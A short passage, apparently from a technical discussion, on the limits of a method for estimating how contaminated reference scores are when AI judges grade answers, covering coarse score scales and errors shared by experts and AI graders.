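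If both the judges and the references use a scale with only a few levels, such as 1 to 5, the method can't determine how contaminated the references are, no matter how many references there are. When the judges use such a scale, the method needs at least three references with finely graded scores, which expert referees rarely give.

Experts can score an answer that has no key, even if they can't be sure it is correct, so testers could obtain reference scores. But the formula counts any error that affects the judges and the references equally as part of the answer's quality, so a proof would still look good if experts and AI graders all missed the same gap in it.
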